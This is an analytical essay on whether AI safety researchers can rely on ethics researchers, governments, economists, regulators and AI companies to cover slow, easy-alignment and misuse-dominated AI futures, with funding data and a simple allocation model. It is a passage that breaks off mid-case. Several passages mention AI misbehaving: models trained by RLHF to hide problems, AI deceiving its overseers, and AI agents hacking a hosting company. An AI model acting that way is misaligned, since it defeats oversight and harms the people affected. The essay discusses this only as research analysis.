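# The division of labor between AI safety and other communities over slow, easy-alignment and misuse-dominated AI futures

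## The three futures and the five communities

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. The people in it cannot prepare for every way the technology might develop, so some of them concentrate on the futures in which a small number of worried people could change the outcome most. That choice gives less weight to futures in which AI changes society slowly, AI systems turn out easy to steer, or most of the harm comes from people who use AI to hurt others. One common defense is that AI ethics researchers, national security bodies, economists, competition authorities and the mainstream AI companies already cover those futures. This claim about a division of labor could be false even if each group does its own work well, because nobody divided the work among them.

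### Alignment, misuse, takeoff and leverage

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. According to the report, the intentions may be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. This matters because a system that does exactly what its developer wants is aligned with the developer but may serve everyone else badly.

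Misuse, which Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, means using AI to cause harm on purpose. They list it alongside malfunctions, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended, and systemic risks, which arise as widespread use of AI changes behavior, organizations and social structures. They count loss of control as a malfunction, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

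Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual mechanism is a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how this loop can run through software, chip design or chip production, each at its own speed. The note compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development by itself: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. According to the note, a later date probably means a slower takeoff, since whatever makes each improvement harder both delays the start and slows what follows. The speed of takeoff is separate from how quickly hospitals, courts or armies change as a result, and the word "slow" causes confusion when people mix up the two.

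Leverage is how much a given amount of effort improves the outcome if a particular future happens. It leaves out how likely that future is, so anyone deciding what to work on has to multiply leverage by that probability. Forethought splits leverage into two parts. If p is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, V is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, and a future after a takeover is worth nothing, then the expected value of the future is p × V. Work that raises p by Δp is worth Δp × V, and work that raises V by ΔV is worth p × ΔV.

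Suppose p is already 0.95. Work against takeover can raise it by at most 0.05, while an improvement in V counts at 95 percent of its full value. If p were 0.5, the same improvement would count at only half. So when a future looks safe from takeover, there is less to gain from work against takeover and more from work on everything else.

### Three futures

In a slow future, AI's effects on society unfold over years or decades with visible warning, even if capabilities advance fast. Much of the writing on existential risk describes something more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord treats a catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts this with an accumulative path, in which smaller harms that people usually classify as ethical or social policy issues add up until they pass a critical threshold.

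Public utilities are a plausible setting. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the ability to manage the risks is improving. Suppose this continues for another fifteen years. Each power company gradually hands more of its scheduling and fault-finding to AI, the engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and regulators approve each step on its own merits. Then a fault in software that all the companies share cuts power to several regions in winter, and nobody on staff remembers how to restore it manually. There were warnings at every stage, but nobody was responsible for assessing the stages' combined effect.

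In an easy-alignment future, ordinary training methods make AI systems do what their developers intend, and the remaining dangers come from who directs the systems and what that does to society. Dictators have always needed other people, such as clerks and soldiers, to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If AI aligned with a dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state, the dictator would no longer need them, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, and AI-controlled militaries could also make coups more likely.

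*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably cautions that concentrated power does not amount to catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why the available means of correction fail. In the dictator's case, they fail because the AI has replaced the people who might have done the correcting. Catastrophe could also come without a dictator, through the slow loss of human influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes.

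In a misuse-dominated future, most of the serious harm comes from people who deliberately use AI to do damage. The standard example is an epidemic started by a few people with modest training who could not have engineered the pathogen without expert help from a model. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among experts from several countries, warned in April 2026 that AI's growing skill at tasks such as pathogen design was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

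How close a misuse-dominated future is remains uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and that it is hard to tell how much material barriers still hold novices back. There is less doubt about hacking, since criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

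The three definitions concern the pace of social change, the success of training and the source of harm, so a single future can fit all of them. For example, AI could spread through the economy over twenty years and do exactly what its users ask, with the worst harm coming from users who ask for help with fraud, blackmail and eventually a weapon. A future can also fit one definition without fitting all three. AI systems in a slow future could pursue aims of their own, and a future dominated by misuse could turn bad in a week.

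### What "slow" can still mean

The future can still be slow because society takes time to adapt to capable AI models. Hospitals have to rewrite their procedures, regulators have to approve new drugs, and courts have to decide who pays when an AI's advice is wrong. People who expected a slow future might once have expected the technology itself to level off, but that is hard to argue in December 2026, when AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

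Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend this version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organizations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

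The 2026 essay charts its position on two axes, how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the downstream bottlenecks. People who take only AI's power seriously expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit them.

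In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a skeptic answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the skeptic is right about the bottleneck but should go on to ask whether drug testing could become faster without becoming less safe.

They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof but not whether reorganizing a hospital has improved it. If the gap is real, it helps to explain how mathematics can change within a year while most workplaces change much less. The argument is weakest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, because capabilities might then advance faster than any institution can adjust. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun testing for it.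 In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. The team plans to repeat the trials with better models, which may produce different results.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude from this picture that alignment is only one part of a broad portfolio of defenses, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today." Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of societal systems to absorb, adapt to and recover from shocks. It includes work such as strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats. Kapoor and colleagues have a stake in the claim, since they make it while announcing STABL, a nonprofit that will work partly on resilience.

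Funding may also be coming. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. A pledge of that size makes it harder to describe resilience budgets as "neglected", but it does not yet protect infrastructure such as power grids. The lag that Pendleton and colleagues describe suggests that the defenses themselves are still neglected.

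### Who else is at work

People who choose their work by leverage tend to discount all three futures, for one of two reasons. They may expect a good result by default, because slow change gives institutions time to react, easy alignment removes a hard technical problem, and states have long experience with terrorists and criminals. Or they may expect crowding, where extra effort is worth less because many people already work on the problem. A Forethought note makes both points about longer timelines, where there is probably less takeover risk to remove and governments and philanthropists have had longer to notice the risk and spend money on it. But it tentatively recommends long timelines to people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, because p is higher there. The case for a discount is therefore strongest for work against takeover. Whether it extends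 to work on failing grids, dictators and epidemics depends on whether many people already work on those problems.

The safety community consists of researchers, funders and organizations whose main motive is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. It can do technical research, test models for dangerous abilities, give grants and advise governments, but it has no legal power over anyone.

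AI ethics researchers, most of them in universities and nonprofits, study how AI affects people's rights and treatment. Their long-standing subjects include discrimination, surveillance and privacy. They work through publications, audits of systems in use and public criticism.

National security bodies protect a country against hostile states, terrorists and serious criminals. They include intelligence agencies, defense ministries and, for AI, government testing centers. They have secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that nobody outside can match. However, the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), has only $10 million a year to test AI for the United States, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

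Economists study how AI changes jobs, wages, growth and the distribution of income. Bengio and colleagues found that they disagree about whether new jobs will make up for the lost ones. Their tools are data, models and forecasts, which have an effect only when a government or a central bank acts on them.

Competition authorities, such as the Federal Trade Commission in the United States and the Competition and Markets Authority in Britain, enforce the laws against monopoly and harmful mergers. They have the legal power to demand internal documents, challenge mergers and, in some countries, fine companies.

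The mainstream AI companies build and sell the models, and they need customers, investors and regulators to trust the product. Of the five communities, they have the most direct control over the models, because they decide how to train a model, what it should refuse and who may use it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models.

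The communities have overlapping memberships. Many people in the safety community work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, as Forethought acknowledges of its own circle, so a company's safety team can belong to both groups. Government testing centers also hire safety researchers and use tools from companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) described one such tool, DualChem, a test from Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Even the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the economist Daron Acemoglu among its authors, along with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

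Overlap between the communities complicates any count of who is working on what. For example, a biologist who now tests AI models on a government salary may have learned to do so on a grant from a safety funder. Her work counts as the government's, but the government might not be doing it if the safety community had not been involved.

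## The argument for leaving these futures to others

### What industry will do by default

In April 2022 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, made an early version of the argument for relying on others. It covered only alignment research and began with the speed of takeoff. In a slow takeoff, as Shlegeris used the term, AI is already a very big deal before anyone builds a system as generally capable as a person. In a fast takeoff, earlier AI has changed the world much less by the time that system arrives.

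If takeoff is fast, the danger of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. Most companies and universities get no clear warning, so they have little reason to act, and the people who already worry about catastrophe end up responsible for most alignment research. Their job is then much like any other research job, in that they want a technical problem solved and try to solve it.

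If takeoff is slow, many parts of the alignment problem will appear early, in systems too weak to threaten everyone. For example, a shopping assistant might mislead customers, and the company that sells it would lose money until it found a fix. Industry would then do a lot of alignment work for commercial reasons. Shlegeris concluded that people worried about AI risk should work out which parts of the problem nobody will handle by default, and work on those. On this view, they are collaborating with a much larger group of future AI researchers, who will have to align powerful systems but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

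Shlegeris gave an example from research on human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. Reducing the number of ratings needed did not seem to Shlegeris a good project for the safety community, because other researchers would want the same thing and would probably achieve it quickly. Helping people supervise AI on tasks they find hard to check seemed better, because Shlegeris thought it mattered for preventing a takeover and expected the wider field to put it off.

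Choosing a project therefore depends on forecasting what will become obvious, to whom, and when. Someone who cites the argument as a reason to leave slow futures alone uses its prediction that industry will help but leaves out its advice to look for what industry will miss.

The prediction is also hard to extend beyond alignment. A company has a commercial reason to fix a model that disobeys its customers, but much less reason to worry about a customer using an obedient model to rig an election, at least until a scandal affects the company. So even if Shlegeris was right about industry and alignment, somebody else would have to work on misuse and the concentration of power.

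### Problems that training hides

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed that fast and slow takeoffs differ in this way but denied that a slow one makes the danger more obvious. Wentworth argued that developers will by default train their systems to conceal problems, and that they were already doing so with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of training on ratings. RLHF rewards a model for behavior that raters do not label as bad, so bad behavior that they overlook survives the training. Companies also have a reason to prefer this result, since a model with hidden problems looks just like a model with none.

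Shlegeris replied that people would notice anyway. Most machine learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way that users somewhat disliked, and they knew it largely from using Facebook. Once people used fairly smart AI systems every day, they would see that the systems were slightly misaligned, and small AI disasters would be stronger evidence. Shlegeris added that many people had become more worried about takeover over the previous five years simply because they had watched AI get smarter.

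Wentworth thought the Facebook example stopped too early. If users dislike a feed that chases clicks, the company changes the formula and the complaint goes away. An echo chamber lasts longer because each user's own feed looks fine, but outsiders eventually notice and pressure the company. After many rounds of this, the remaining problems are those that nobody notices or that nobody traces to the feed.

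In an August 2022 essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on the manager's dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before, or more. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived companies routinely rewarding people for hiding problems because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology.

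The essay also states the case for choosing work by leverage very plainly. If people can find and fix AI's problems by trial and error, humanity probably survives, so anyone who wants to improve the odds of survival should concentrate on worlds where trial and error fails. These include worlds with a fast takeoff and worlds where AI behaves well in order to deceive its overseers.

But several of Wentworth's other examples come from the futures that this reasoning tends to discount. In one, a user asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The AI supplies a design that works as advertised, and the user shares it online. Nobody asks whether the generator could be turned into a bomb until people start making bombs. The AI did what the user asked, and the harm came from misuse. Another example is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed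 people's brains. A laboratory test would have needed decades and a huge number of people to reveal the damage. This example corresponds to a slow future in which trial and error fails because feedback takes too long. If Wentworth is right about where to concentrate effort, that effort should cover parts of all three futures.

Some of the evidence since 2022 favors Shlegeris. OpenAI's agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the kind of visible accident that Shlegeris expected to come before any catastrophe. But the response still drew on people from the safety community. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation.

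Visible problems can also get fixes that do not last. In one reply to Shlegeris, a hypothetical engineer makes a self-driving car behave by adding many small patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. None of these patches would help align a more general system. Another reply was that if takeoff lasts N years and the necessary research takes N + 1, people who wait for the warning will finish too late, however large N is. Adding researchers may not help much, because some of the work must be done in sequence and new ideas take years to spread.

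Wentworth's claim about hidden problems is harder to check, because a problem nobody has noticed leaves no record. The closest test is to look at a fault that raters tend to reward, such as a chatbot's flattery, and see who noticed it and who made the company act.

### Who does the alignment research now

One commenter rejected Shlegeris's premise that people worried about AI risk would do most of the alignment research in a fast takeoff. By most reasonable definitions of alignment, the commenter wrote, people with other motives were already doing most of it. The commenter expected some readers to defend the premise with a narrower definition, and objected to two. The first counts only methods likely to work on superintelligent systems, but the commenter argued that nobody knows which methods those are and that the safety community had been too quick to dismiss crude ones. The second counts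 only research meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, which would make the premise true by definition.

Later figures support the commenter, at least on headcount. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behavior a little at a time. These staff are mostly on the companies' own training teams, and most of the industry funds the work. The review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. These numbers are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

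Arb also says that for iterative alignment to be enough, progress would have to be smooth, deception hard for models, and dangerous capabilities harder to produce than alignment. These conditions nearly describe an easy-alignment future. In that future, the 500 people are covering the technical problem and the safety community can safely do something else. If alignment is hard, many of the 500 may be making only superficial improvements, so judging from the headcount who covers alignment requires an assumption about which future is coming.

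The history of RLHF only partly supports the idea that industry will do useful alignment work "by default". *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 study built on a table of 323 events in the field's history, found that papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as the method became standard practice. This growth supports Shlegeris's prediction that industry would take up useful alignment methods. But the study also traces RLHF back to safety research in 2016 and 2017. People worried about AI helped develop the method that industry scaled up, and it is hard to know how long it would have taken to find without them. The method's wide adoption also doesn't address Wentworth's objection, which was to RLHF itself.

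### More time and more help

The 2026 note from Forethought extends the argument beyond alignment research. In the note, "takeover impact" means making a takeover less likely, and "trajectory impact" means improving a future without one. If AI research is not fully automated until 2045, hospitals, schools and governments will have two decades with less capable AI first, though a long timeline is not quite the same as a slow future.

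A slower takeoff would give governments and philanthropists longer to start spending on takeover risk. Forethought also expects them to understand the problem better by then, so their money would achieve more. There would also be a period when people could use trustworthy AI systems of roughly human ability to work on the risk. All of this makes the world more likely to deal with the risk without the safety community's help, which limits how much the community could still reduce it.

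Trajectory impact becomes more valuable as takeover becomes less likely. So if outsiders help reduce takeover risk, that is a reason to put more effort into the other problems, unless outsiders are solving those too.

Forethought expects extra warning to help most with dangers that nearly everybody would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophes such as pandemics first, followed by concentration of power, damage to society's ability to know what is true, and the corruption of human values. Concentration of power belongs below pandemics because some people want the power for themselves. If this ordering is right, relying on other communities should work best for engineered pandemics and worst for slow changes in what people care about.

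In the note's appendix, two contributors separately guess how likely humanity is to avoid various bad outcomes over roughly the next century, assuming that AI does not take over. One of these outcomes is extreme concentration of power, defined as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all of the world's resources. The contributors put the chance of avoiding it at 76 and 80 percent if AI research is fully automated in 2027, 80 and 87 percent if that happens in 2035, and 75 and 80 percent if it happens in 2045. Their estimates for avoiding other global catastrophes, mainly wars and biological weapons, range from 95 to 98.5 percent.

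By these guesses, concentration of power threatens several times as much of the future's value as an engineered pandemic does. However, they count a catastrophe only if it causes extinction or damages civilization's long-run prospects. A pandemic that killed 50 million people but left institutions intact might not count, so anyone who cares mainly about people alive now should rate the stakes of misuse much higher.

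Combining all the factors, the contributors found the future most valuable if automation comes in 2035. One valued it 29 percent more than a future with automation in 2027, and the other 54 percent more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start now may be able to reduce risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario and should focus on short timelines, while funders should aim closer to 2035. It also admits that the contributors could easily have ranked the short scenario highest if they had done the exercise on another day. The estimates are too fragile to justify neglecting any of the scenarios, but the distinction between the two kinds of impact does not depend on them.

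### Where the safety community's money goes

Relying on others makes sense as a division of labor only if the safety community concentrates on something else. The community's spending partly meets that condition. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its separate biosecurity grants are smaller but growing just as fast, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

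These totals do not show how much of the AI money goes to work on misuse, but the funder's calls for proposals give some idea. *Request for Proposals* (2025), from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. It focused on the risk that AI systems would pursue goals nobody gave them and covered misuse only peripherally, for instance in research on making models forget virology or ways to break into computers. But a separate Coefficient Giving call on AI governance named both deliberate misuse and loss of control as possible causes of catastrophe.

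Coefficient Giving also prepares for slower futures. One of its teams plans specifically for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. It has also approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and is adding programs on the economics of AI.

The wider field looks similar. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists expected grants for 2026 that add up to roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. Two of the large funders it covers include misuse or closely related subjects among their priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give $100 million, names AI misuse as one of its three interests within AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, with an estimated $250 million, names biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Even if both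 funders spent all of this money on misuse and social effects, it would be about a fifth of the total.

The OpenAI Foundation's program shows how quickly the balance could change. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but the foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle." When he wrote, the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. He notes that its $25 billion commitment also covers life sciences and curing disease, so only part of it is for resilience.

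The imbalance is greater at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the fund's 89 recommended organizations by subject and found that about 86 percent of $34 million went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. The AI category combines work on misuse with other AI work, so the share for misuse could be larger than the biosecurity figure suggests.

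Research is harder to measure, partly because of how people define the field. Arb deliberately leaves misuse, policy and resilience out of its review, so a reader who took it for a survey of all safety work would conclude that nobody studies them. The review's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, still includes some misuse research. It lists six papers that test models for knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, compared with 13 on whether models can act autonomously. The site also includes the filters and monitors that companies put around finished models, partly to catch misuse.

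Paper counts probably understate work on weapons, since some of it is too sensitive to publish. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, withholds part of its research agenda for that reason. Governments have also become important funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money for the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, and UK AISI offers grants of up to £200,000 for research on subjects including cyberattacks and misuse.

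The safety community spends a noticeable minority of its money on misuse, much of it labeled as biosecurity. Spending on social effects such as lost jobs or concentrated power is harder to find in these figures. The community still works on the three futures, but it depends on other people for most of that work.

### Four questions about coverage

Those people's interest in the subject does not show that they are doing the work. In the discussion of Shlegeris's post, one participant cited bias in machine learning as a problem that the field had come to take seriously within about five years. Another replied that much hand-wringing had not produced settled, legally required practices like those that keep bridges standing. For a division of labor, coverage means work that bears on how a future goes badly and could change the outcome.

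None of the sources above provides a test for it. The eight cases below use four questions. One is whether the community works on the right subject. An economist who forecasts unemployment is studying a slow future, but the forecast helps little if the real danger is that a government stops listening to its citizens because it no longer needs their labor.

It also matters whether the community has enough means, such as money, expertise or legal power. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, found that regulators had the authority to test the most advanced models but could not yet test for the right risks or compare the results.

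A community that works on the right subject and has enough resources still needs a motive that would last once the work became expensive or unpopular. Companies fix faults that drive customers away, but they may leave a fault that customers enjoy. An agency may work hard on a risk under one government and drop it under the next.

The last question is whether the work is independent of the safety community's money and people. Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to fill the gap in testing capacity. The AI Safety Fund, which supports research and standardized evaluations of AI models, got its money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Even excellent work of this kind can be a poor reason for safety funders to leave, because it might shrink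 or stop when they do.

### How much coverage is enough

A simple model shows why the answers matter so much. Suppose that returns to effort are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources brings the same benefit. Going from 50 units of effort to 100 then helps as much as going from 500 to 1,000. If total effort R brings a benefit of k × ln R, one more unit brings about k / R. The expected value of that unit is

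p × V × k / R

Here p is the probability that a particular future happens, V is how much is at stake in it, and k measures how well the problem responds to effort. (Forethought uses p differently, for the chance of avoiding a takeover.) The total effort is

R = S + f × N

where S is what the safety community spends on that future, N is what everyone else spends on the subject, and f is the share of N that counts as coverage. If f is 1, all of the outside spending helps. If f is close to 0, nearly all of it goes to the wrong subject, or fails to change anything, or would vanish without the safety community's support.

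The figures in this comparison of two futures are only illustrative. A fast future with hard alignment has a probability of 0.2 and receives 50 units of effort. A misuse-dominated future has a probability of 0.5 and receives 1,000 units, none from the safety community. The comparison assumes k is the same in both. The table gives the value of an extra unit of effort on misuse relative to an extra unit on the fast future.

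| Share of outside spending that counts (f) | Effective effort on misuse (R) | Relative value, equal stakes | Relative value, misuse stakes one-tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.125 | 125 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.0125 | 12.5 | 10 | 1 |

If the stakes are equal and all the outside spending on misuse counts, the extra unit does eight times as much good in the fast future, even though that future is less likely. If only a twentieth of that spending counts, the unit does 2.5 times as much good against misuse. The two options are equally good when an eighth of it counts (f = 0.125). So a community that assumed all 1,000 units going to misuse counted could be making a large mistake that it couldn't detect from the size of the budget.

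The result can reverse again if the misuse future threatens only a tenth as much value. The tie then moves to f = 0.0125, so nearly all of the outside spending would have to be useless before the safety community should switch. A person who accepts Forethought's low estimates of lasting damage from catastrophes might therefore leave misuse to others despite poor coverage. The same argument would not work for concentration of power, because Forethought's estimates of the damage are much higher there.

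Even when the model favors misuse, it supports moving only part of the safety community's money there. Suppose the stakes are equal, f = 0.05, and the safety community controls all 50 units in the fast future. As it moves money to misuse, the value of another unit falls there and rises in the fast future. The two values become equal after it has moved about 21 units. Real safety funders already spend something on misuse, so they have made part of that move.

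The model has some weaknesses. As R approaches zero, the value of the next unit grows without limit, but in practice the first few dollars may buy nothing because a laboratory needs a minimum budget to open. The model also treats f as fixed, but the safety community may be able to raise it. With N at 1,000, raising f from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 10 units of effective effort. If a grant of one unit could do that, perhaps by paying for experts that a testing agency lacks, it would achieve ten times as much as one unit spent directly on work against misuse.

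The cases that follow are evidence about f. They cannot supply an exact figure, because budgets do not record which spending changed the outcome. But they can show whether a community's work answers the four questions well enough for f to be near one half, or so badly that one hundredth is more realistic. In this example, that difference is enough to change where the next unit should go.

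## AI ethics research: what its papers study and leave out

AI ethics researchers seem well placed to cover a slow future because they study systems that governments and companies already use on people. They mainly produce published research, so counting how many of their papers address each subject gives a first estimate of what they cover.

### What the papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made such a count for 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). The ethics papers come from the full proceedings since 2018 of the field's two largest conferences, with 833 from AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and 937 from FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency). Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 383 papers from an earlier review and gathered another 1,397 from individual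 researchers and organizations such as Anthropic and RAND. They stopped collecting papers on July 9, 2025.

Two researchers first used software that groups related words and papers to get an idea of the subjects. They then agreed, over three rounds, on 60 categories of risk for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them read the title and abstract of every paper and chose up to three categories for it. The papers appeared in random order, and the categories were reshuffled for each paper so that their position in the list would not influence the choice. The same researcher also labeled the papers choosing from both lists, which showed where the fields overlap.

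Nearly half of the ethics papers, 843, concern bias in automated decisions, such as software that scores loan applicants and wrongly marks down one group. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity together account for 2,028 of the 4,140 labels on ethics papers. Malicious use accounts for 33 labels, less than 1 percent, and most of those papers date from 2024 or later. The table shows the number of ethics papers on selected subjects. The same paper can count in up to three rows.

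| Subject | Ethics papers (of 1,770) |
|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 |
| Gaps in liability and accountability | 161 |
| Erosion of civic discourse and social justice | 127 |
| Lack of recourse against automated decisions | 97 |
| Corporate capture of regulation | 75 |
| Mass data collection, often without consent | 74 |
| Management and surveillance of workers by algorithm | 22 |
| Lost jobs, wage polarization and mass unemployment | 15 |
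| Deepfakes and impersonation | 12 |
| Deskilling and over-automation | 9 |
| Jailbreaking and cyberattacks | 7 |

Three of these subjects appear almost only in the ethics papers: the management of workers by algorithm, data collection without consent, and recourse (a person's means of challenging a decision). A safety researcher might reasonably leave them to the ethics field, but a subject can get little attention even in the field it belongs to. Seven years of conferences produced only 22 papers on managing workers by algorithm. Even fewer papers study deskilling, which made the blackout in the earlier power-grid example so hard to end.

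The safety papers are spread more evenly. The most common label, poor choices in model design, applies to 282 papers. Another 145 papers deal with wrongly specified goals or rewards, and 120 with AI systems that seek things like resources or survival because these help with almost any goal. Only 21 are about designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, 40 about new or more effective cyberattacks, and 20 about political destabilization and coups. Another 82 study jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The safety papers therefore do more on misuse than the ethics papers, but misuse is still a small part of both collections.

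Research on AI law, governance and philosophy often appears outside the two conferences, so some subjects that look rare may be more common than they seem. The safety collection depends on which organizations Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose. They left out blog posts, where safety researchers discuss much of their newest work, and papers about a single application, such as safe AI for electrical grids, so the collection can't be used to tell whether safety researchers study blackouts. An abstract may also omit a paper's secondary subjects, and with only one annotator, it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. A gap as large as the one between bias and malicious use would probably remain if these problems were corrected, but the order of the smallest categories might change.

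### What a clean split can miss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways AI ethics and AI safety deal with their disagreements. The two fields can attack each other, avoid the subject, share conferences while keeping separate agendas, or work out where they disagree and cooperate on the rest. Under the third, which they call compartmentalized coexistence, AI ethics handles fairness and AI safety handles alignment. This is close to the division of labor that people cite as a reason to leave slow futures to others.

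They warn that important problems can then go unaddressed because they belong partly to AI ethics and partly to AI safety. Suppose a welfare agency's model starts rejecting valid claims because its developers carelessly rewarded it for saving money. A fairness audit might find only that it treats all groups the same. Safety researchers might have recognized the badly chosen reward, but they may never look at a welfare model. Each field knows something useful about the fault, but nobody is responsible for combining that knowledge.

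This warning rests on argument, because the count can't detect a problem that both fields missed. The count does show that the two fields share several concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and models that nobody can explain. The language of their abstracts has also become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved toward ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of this convergence may come from AI writing tools that make all papers sound alike.

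AI safety and AI ethics researchers are more likely to notice a shared problem if they work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups collaborate. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords from both fields, then used a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

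Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations among authors with at least two of these papers stay inside one field. This probably exaggerates the separation, because the calculation seems either to omit authors with a mixed record, who make up more than half of the total (2,328 of 4,564), or to assign each of them to one field. The percentages for safety (73.5), ethics (68.2) and the whole network (83.1) fit together exactly if everyone in the calculation is counted as belonging to just one field. However, one keyword from the other field is enough to make an author "mixed", so many of them may do little real work across the two fields.

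Roytburg and Miller also write that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The 5 percent of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. The concentration is therefore weak evidence of a divide, because a few prolific authors connect most of the network however its members are labeled. Stronger evidence is that only 16.9 percent of cross-field pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

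### A fraud model in Sweden

Research counts as coverage only if it can change what happens, and in Sweden it probably did. In 2013, the Social Insurance Agency introduced a machine learning system that gave benefit applicants a risk score, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency used the system on parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child.

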